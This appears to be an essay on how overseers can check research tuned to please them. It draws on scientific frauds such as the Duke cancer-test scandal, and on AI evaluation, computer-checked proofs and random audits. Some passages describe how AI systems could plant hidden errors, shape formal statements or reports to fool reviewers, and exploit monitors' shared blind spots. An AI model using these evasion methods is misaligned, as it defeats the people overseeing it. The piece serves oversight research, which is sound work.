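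The argument holds despite this objection, but nobody can use famous frauds to estimate how often review fails. With AI, researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. However, planted errors may be easier to find than errors that have survived training on human approval.

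### Surprising frauds and true expectations

Some frauds reported results that experts did not expect. According to Goodstein, physicists began to doubt Schön when he announced his startling single-molecule transistor in late 2001. This suggests that surprising results can attract scrutiny, but *Science* also celebrated his work that year.

The first premise could still hold if Schön gave physicists what they hoped for, if not what they expected, which is plausible. But the premise explains nothing if every successful fraud counts as well fitted to its judges. A fair test has to establish what the judges want before they see the work, as Mahoney tried to do by choosing reviewers from a behaviourist journal.

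A more practical objection is that experts usually expect a result because it is true. If they distrusted every result they expected, they would waste time and reject a lot of good work. Human approval is useful in training AI for the same reason.

This is a good reason not to treat agreement as a sign of fraud. But a fabricated paper can still do harm when its conclusion is true, because readers become too sure of it. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a claim, and an honest study would support it 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A supportive study should make the reader about 99% sure. If the maker would have reported support whatever happened, the reader should still be only 90% sure. A reader who takes such a study as honest faces a chance of being wrong about eight times higher than they think, which matters if the claim is that a drug or an AI system is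 safe.

### Differences between human and AI makers

AI can produce far more research than people can, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this to pressure reviewers to check it quickly. The papers may also share mistakes, because copies of the same model wrote them. Suppose a safety team thinks there is an even chance that a new model is unsafe because it secretly pursues its own goals. Ten papers test the model, and all ten clear it. Each would always clear a safe model and would clear an unsafe one half the time. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would clear any model, the chance that it is unsafe is about 9%.

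AI may also make kinds of mistakes that reviewers have not learned to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

An agent working alone also has no colleagues like the two at AEG who knew that Rupp had no accelerator. Goodstein observes that scientists seldom repeat each other's experiments and usually discover an error when later work based on it fails. Waiting for errors to emerge this way may be more dangerous with AI, because people may discover an error in a safety assessment of a powerful AI system only after the system has done serious harm.

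In other ways AI work should be easier to check. Rank protects human researchers. Journals took a median of 79 months to retract falsified papers when a senior researcher was implicated, and 22 months when only junior researchers were. A model cannot threaten a student's career, although the company that sells the model may have its own reasons to defend it. A large body of work can also help investigators, as it did when Carlisle compared 168 of Fujii's trials.

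Developers can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes, and they can rerun the agent with one condition changed, as the researchers did in the simulated shop. Rerunning it under the same conditions may only repeat the same mistake, so this does not replace independent replication. Outsiders depend on the developer for access and cannot rerun a model once the company withdraws it.

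## Which checks exposed tuned work and which it passed

Whether a check exposes tuned work depends mostly on whether the maker could shape what the overseer examined. Authors control every word of a manuscript. The Piltdown forger controlled the colour and shape of the bones, but had no reason to think that anyone would measure their nitrogen. The table compares eight checks on this basis, including the cancer trials at Duke University, described below, where the makers also shaped the evidence for an audit.

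| Check | Could the maker shape what the overseer examined? | Helped to expose | Failed or came to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Yes, all of it | The MIT paper | Piltdown, Rupp, Schön, Stapel, Duke |
| Replication | No, but the maker could explain away a failure | Rupp, Schön | Stapel |
| Statistics on side details | Only by knowing which details mattered | Fujii, Schön | Most other retracted drug trials |
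| Confirmed provenance | Not if someone independent kept the record | Piltdown, Fujii | Stapel, because nobody asked the schools |
| Process evidence | Often, because the maker usually supplies it | Stapel, Duke | Schön, who had deleted his data |
| Insiders | Partly, by keeping them away from the work | Rupp, Stapel | Duke |
| Experts from another field | Less easily | Piltdown, the MIT paper, Duke | A dentist's early objection to Piltdown |
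| Tests unknown to the maker | No | Piltdown, Rupp | None of these cases |

### How each check weakens

Expert readers can catch contradictions that the maker overlooked and claims that break known physical limits, such as Rupp's coherence lengths. Atkinson published that objection in 1926, but Rupp kept working as a physicist for another eight years. Expert reading also quickly becomes less effective, because reviewers tell authors what they disliked and dishonest authors can use the objections to revise. Journals can't withhold the objections, because honest authors need them.

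Fraud can survive replication, even though nobody can control what another laboratory will measure. Rupp and Schön could blame failed replications on other people's skill or equipment, and replication cannot expose invented evidence for a claim that happens to be true. Makers who expect others to repeat their work may also drift towards claims that are expensive to replicate. For AI research that runs entirely on a computer, writing new code from the description of the method is a better test than running the same code again.

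Statistical tests of side details, such as Fujii's baseline figures and Schön's duplicated noise, work until fabricators learn which details auditors check. One remedy is to use many such tests. If five independent tests each have a 20% chance of catching a particular fabrication, together they have a 67% chance. If the fabricator has learned how to pass three of them, the chance falls to 36%, which is still useful. Each extra test also brings more false alarms, so an auditor who finds a suspicious result should request records before accusing anyone.

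The overseer confirms provenance by asking someone other than the maker where the data came from. A single call to a school would have exposed Stapel. This check is less useful when the maker has altered real data or when the source has a stake in the result.

Process evidence can be very informative, as the workflow audits of AI research agents showed, but the maker often decides what to keep and hand over. A record that software makes automatically and the maker cannot edit is better evidence than one assembled on request.

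Insiders see things that nobody prepared for an audience, such as a laboratory with no room for an accelerator. Stapel's junior colleagues had to risk their careers to report what they knew. Someone who fears being reported can work alone, as Schön mostly did. A developer can have a different model monitor an AI agent's actions, but that model may have learned the same blind spots.

Experts from another field have different expectations, and satisfying two audiences is harder than satisfying one, as the materials scientist's objections to the MIT paper showed. But outsiders also misunderstand things that are normal in the field, so specialists can easily dismiss them even when they are right. If a journal always consulted the same second field, makers would learn to satisfy its experts too.

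A test the maker doesn't know about is the hardest to prepare for, which is why Straub withheld his main objections until Rupp's paper was in print. But a secret test stops being secret once an overseer uses it to reject something and explains why. The changed-expectation test for sycophancy stays useful longer, because each question looks ordinary on its own and the evidence is the difference between two answers. Developers can still spoil it by training a model on the test questions.

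### A test for choosing chemotherapy

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that they could use gene activity in a tumour to predict which chemotherapy drug would work. Doctors badly wanted such a test. About 70% of patients with ovarian cancer respond to the standard first treatment, for example, and a test would spare the others a useless drug.

The method used a panel of about 60 cancer cell lines on which the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tests new drugs. The researchers chose the lines most sensitive and most resistant to a drug, and looked for genes whose activity differed between the two groups. They used those genes to build a model that classified a patient's tumour as sensitive or resistant. *Discover* magazine named the work one of the year's top six genetics stories. Three trials at Duke, which used the tests to choose treatments for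 breast and lung cancer, had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012).

Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the tests too, and asked the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes to look into them. The two could not reproduce the results from the published description. They wrote to the Duke team for about seven months, until communication broke down, and then worked out what the team must have done.

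In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) describe how they reconstructed a table of gene activity that Duke had posted for the drug doxorubicin without naming the genes or the cell lines. They compared its rows with NCI's public data until they had matched all 8,958. The matches showed which cell lines the team had used, and that the table had the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels reversed. A test with reversed labels would recommend a drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

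The data for testing the model were also wrong. The file listed 122 patient samples, but only 84 were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. Duke replaced the file, but the new version listed 95 samples, of which only 80 were distinct, and six of those had contradictory labels.

The 45 entries in the gene list for another drug, cisplatin, did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones at all. When Baggerly and Coombes shifted the list by one row, as if correcting a misaligned spreadsheet, 41 entries matched the output of Duke's own software. The software did not produce the other four, and two of those could not have come from the experiment because they belonged to a type of chip the original laboratory had not used.

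The Duke paper had singled out those four entries as making biological sense. They represented DNA repair genes, and cells that repair DNA well were already known to resist cisplatin. So biologists had found the list convincing partly because of genes that did not belong on it. The first warning in Baggerly's lecture slides, *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology* (2025), is that people's intuition about what "makes sense" is very poor with data of this kind.

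Baggerly and Coombes also examined a study that seemed to confirm the method in patients. Its best result was a score of 0.943 for one drug, meaning the test had a 94.3% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who responded above one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and their closest reconstruction scored 0.348. When they applied the general method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

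Baggerly and Coombes could do all this because much of the original data was available outside Duke. NCI had published the cell line measurements, and an earlier leukaemia study had published the patient sample data. Duke's researchers controlled only their own files. Baggerly and Coombes also did not have to decide whether anyone had cheated. They described the errors as simple mistakes hidden by poor documentation.

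### What Duke gave its reviewers

Bradford Perez, a Duke medical student working in Potti's laboratory, had already reported problems. In spring 2008 he resigned, took his name off the publications and wrote a memo titled "Research Concerns". According to the *Duke Scandal Timeline*, officials persuaded him not to send a detailed report to the foundation funding his research. Nevins and Potti promised to review the data themselves. The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab* (2015) argues that a proper review then would have exposed the fraud two years earlier.

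In September 2009 Baggerly and Coombes published their paper and NCI asked Duke about the trials. Duke suspended the trials in October and hired two outside statisticians, whose identities it kept secret so that they could speak freely. It asked them whether the Duke researchers had adequately dealt with the errors that Baggerly and Coombes originally reported, and whether the methods, as used in the trials, were still valid.

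Duke had meant to give the reviewers unrestricted access to data and software. During the review, the researchers posted new data on the drugs cisplatin and pemetrexed. Baggerly found that every sample used to validate the tests was mislabelled, and sent Duke a report on 9 November. The reviewers never received it. Duke's leaders later told the Institute of Medicine that they had worried it might "bias" the review. According to the *Duke Scandal Timeline*, Nevins saw the report and asked the leaders to withhold it. The Cancer Letter says that Nevins had the authority to decide which criticisms and documents the reviewers saw.

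The reviewers concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010. But the reviewers also wrote that they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to reproduce the results. They agreed with Nevins and Potti that the pemetrexed test put no patients in danger because no trial was using it, but one trial had used it since opening in October 2007.

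The reviewers may have been competent. The Institute of Medicine thought a thorough review would have taken four to six weeks of intensive work, and doubted that anyone had encouraged them to do one. Sally Kornbluth, then a vice dean at Duke, told the Institute that the outcome would have been different if Duke had sent the reviewers to Baggerly or to NCI's statistician, Lisa McShane. Kornbluth later became president of MIT, and The Tech's *Boston Globe publishes article about Kornbluth's handling of cancer research scandal* (2025) reports renewed criticism of how long Duke took to act.

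### How the Duke work fell

NCI was not satisfied with the review, partly because it could not see the data the reviewers had used. It already had reason to distrust approvals made without data. Two years earlier, without access to the data and code, it had approved a trial of another test by Nevins and Potti, for predicting whether lung cancer would return. When NCI obtained the data and code, it found the model unstable and could not reproduce an earlier result.

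In April 2010 NCI discovered it was partly funding one of the Duke trials, and used this to demand the data and code for the cisplatin and pemetrexed tests. The researchers supplied only the cisplatin material, and McShane's team could not reproduce the published results from it. In June NCI asked Duke for the original measurements.

Then The Cancer Letter made a much simpler check and reported in July that Potti had misstated his credentials. Duke put him on leave and, within days, suspended the trials again. Meanwhile, thirty-one statisticians and bioinformatics experts had written to NCI's director about the tests.

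In October William Barry of Duke compared the cisplatin data that NCI had received with the original laboratory measurements and found that they differed. The test appeared to predict the altered measurements but did not predict the original ones at all. Duke ended the trials, and journals began retracting the papers.

Investigators found similar changes in data on 133 breast cancer patients. MD Anderson had recorded that 34 of them responded to treatment and 99 did not. Duke's version had the same totals but reversed the results of 24 patients, 12 in each direction. Comparing only the totals would not have revealed the changes, even though more than a third of the true responders were mislabeled.

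HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) attributed these changes to Potti, including those in the cisplatin data that NCI received in 2010. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. By this account, even NCI, which pressed Duke harder than any other authority, at first worked from data that Potti had altered. It made progress because it also had the code and kept asking until someone at Duke went back to the source data.

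The Institute of Medicine's inquiry also relied on Duke for information. Its report says that nobody had used Duke's whistleblower channels to bring the problems to the right people, and that the reason was unknown. According to the *Duke Scandal Timeline*, Duke's representatives had told the committee that there were no whistleblowers and had not handed over Perez's memo.

When the audited party selects the evidence, an audit can show at most that this evidence looks sound. Auditors need to choose what to examine, get at least some of it from a source the audited party does not control, and hear from the critics directly. It also helps if auditors have the right to say publicly what they asked for and did not get.

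### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematics has a check that does not depend on convincing anyone. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes out an argument in enough detail for a small program to verify it. The program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and steps already proved, no matter how clear the writing, how famous the author or how plausible the conclusion.

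This matters most when a maker can try many times. Suppose a human referee wrongly accepts one bad proof in a hundred. A maker who submits a hundred different bad proofs then has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Training an AI system on that referee's approval would reward whatever features the accepted bad proofs had. If Lean's checker works correctly, a million attempts to prove a false statement will all fail, so training on its verdicts rewards only valid proofs.

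Suppose an AI system claims to have found a fast way to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false values for *n* variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". There are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The system claims that its method's running time does not grow exponentially with *n*, and supplies a proof that Lean accepts.

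Once Lean has accepted the proof, nobody has to trust the system that wrote it or search the argument for a mistake. This is true even for a computer scientist who had good reason to doubt the claim because they thought such a method impossible.

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this statement matches the system's claim. Here, the claim is that for *every* positive number ε, the method eventually takes less than 2^(ε*n*) steps as *n* grows. If the formal statement required this only for *some* ε, it would be true but worthless, because trying every combination would meet the bound with ε = 2.

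The definitions need the same care. The statement has to cover every 3-SAT puzzle and count a method's steps realistically. If a single step could do unlimited work, any puzzle would be easy. Readers should also check which axioms the proof uses, which Lean can list, since adding one could amount to assuming the conclusion.

Checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim is far less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. But a maker could still shape the statement to fit the overseer's expectations. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof might produce a statement that looks right to a hurried reader but is easier to prove than the intended claim. It is safer for people to write the statement before the system starts looking for a proof, or for several experts to formalise the claim separately and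 prove that their versions are equivalent.

Few claims outside mathematics and computing can be put in this form. Someone could prove that Duke's software carried out a formula correctly, but not that the formula predicted how a patient would respond. Likewise, a proof about an AI system applies to the real system only as far as the assumptions in the formal statement hold for it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

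AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own unreleased models, so outside assessors face the same difficulty as Duke's reviewers. In 2026 METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several reports by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR's degree of access varied between reviews.

Reading alone can reveal a weak argument. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on risks from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report relied on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to indicate much about the overall risk. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

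*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. The reviewers called the review relatively lightweight and said they expected different terms in future.

METR had much closer access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

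METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

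The index shows why an evaluator needs more than one kind of evidence. METR got 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that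 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but someone with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was.

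The public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This may be a good reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could add to the risk. But METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers cannot check whether they would have chosen the same one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish, and wants Congress to see the full report.

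METR had two advantages over Duke's reviewers. It could question employees and study a wide range of internal records, and it could tell readers when a conclusion depended on something Anthropic had removed. Duke's reviewers could not warn anyone about Baggerly's report because they did not know it existed. But METR depended on Anthropic for nearly all its evidence, and it could not list a document that nobody had mentioned.

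As companies get used to evaluators' visits, they may start tailoring material to the evaluators. Records that a company needs for its own decisions, such as forecasts for its next model, are harder to tailor because the company would mislead itself too. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence could also check the first one's interpretation.

### Cost and random audits

Computers can check formal proofs, rerun code, search for duplicated data and repeat a question with a different opinion attached. These checks get cheaper as computing does, so they can keep up with large amounts of AI work. Interviews, visits and calls to the source of the data take people's time. METR's project took about half a person-year of work on one question about one company.

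Overseers who can't examine everything closely can examine a random sample. Random selection is particularly useful with tuned output because it makes expected results as likely to be audited as surprising ones.

Suppose AI agents write 10,000 papers in a year and 5% have a serious flaw. Auditors examine 200 papers in depth and recognise a flaw 80% of the time. On average, they will find eight of the 500 flawed papers and leave 492 in circulation. If each audit took five weeks, about as long as the Duke review took, one person would need about 20 years to audit all 200.

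The audits would be more useful for measuring how common flaws are. If the auditors found flaws in eight of the 200 papers, they could be about 95% confident that the share of papers with flaws they would recognise was between 1.7% and 7.7%. If they found none, the share could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 papers. Auditing more papers would not reveal a mistake that none of the auditors could recognise, even if a whole family of papers rested on it.

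Random audits are good at catching repeat offenders. If each bad paper has a 1.6% chance of being both selected and caught, as in this example, someone like Fujii, who faked 172 papers, would have a 94% chance of being caught at least once, and a 50% chance of being caught within the first 43. Someone who produces only one bad paper would have a 98.4% chance of escaping. A safety assessment that decides whether a company releases a powerful model therefore needs its own full audit, whatever the random sample shows about other work.

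The same model may write thousands of papers, so one confirmed fabrication is a reason to recheck all its work on similar tasks. A small sample is therefore more informative than it would be if each paper had a different human author. But a person may behave better because an audit is possible, while a model's behaviour depends on its training and instructions. Developers can train the model on the audit findings, but they then need new audits, using methods kept out of the training, to tell whether it has stopped making the errors altogether or only those the earlier audits could detect.
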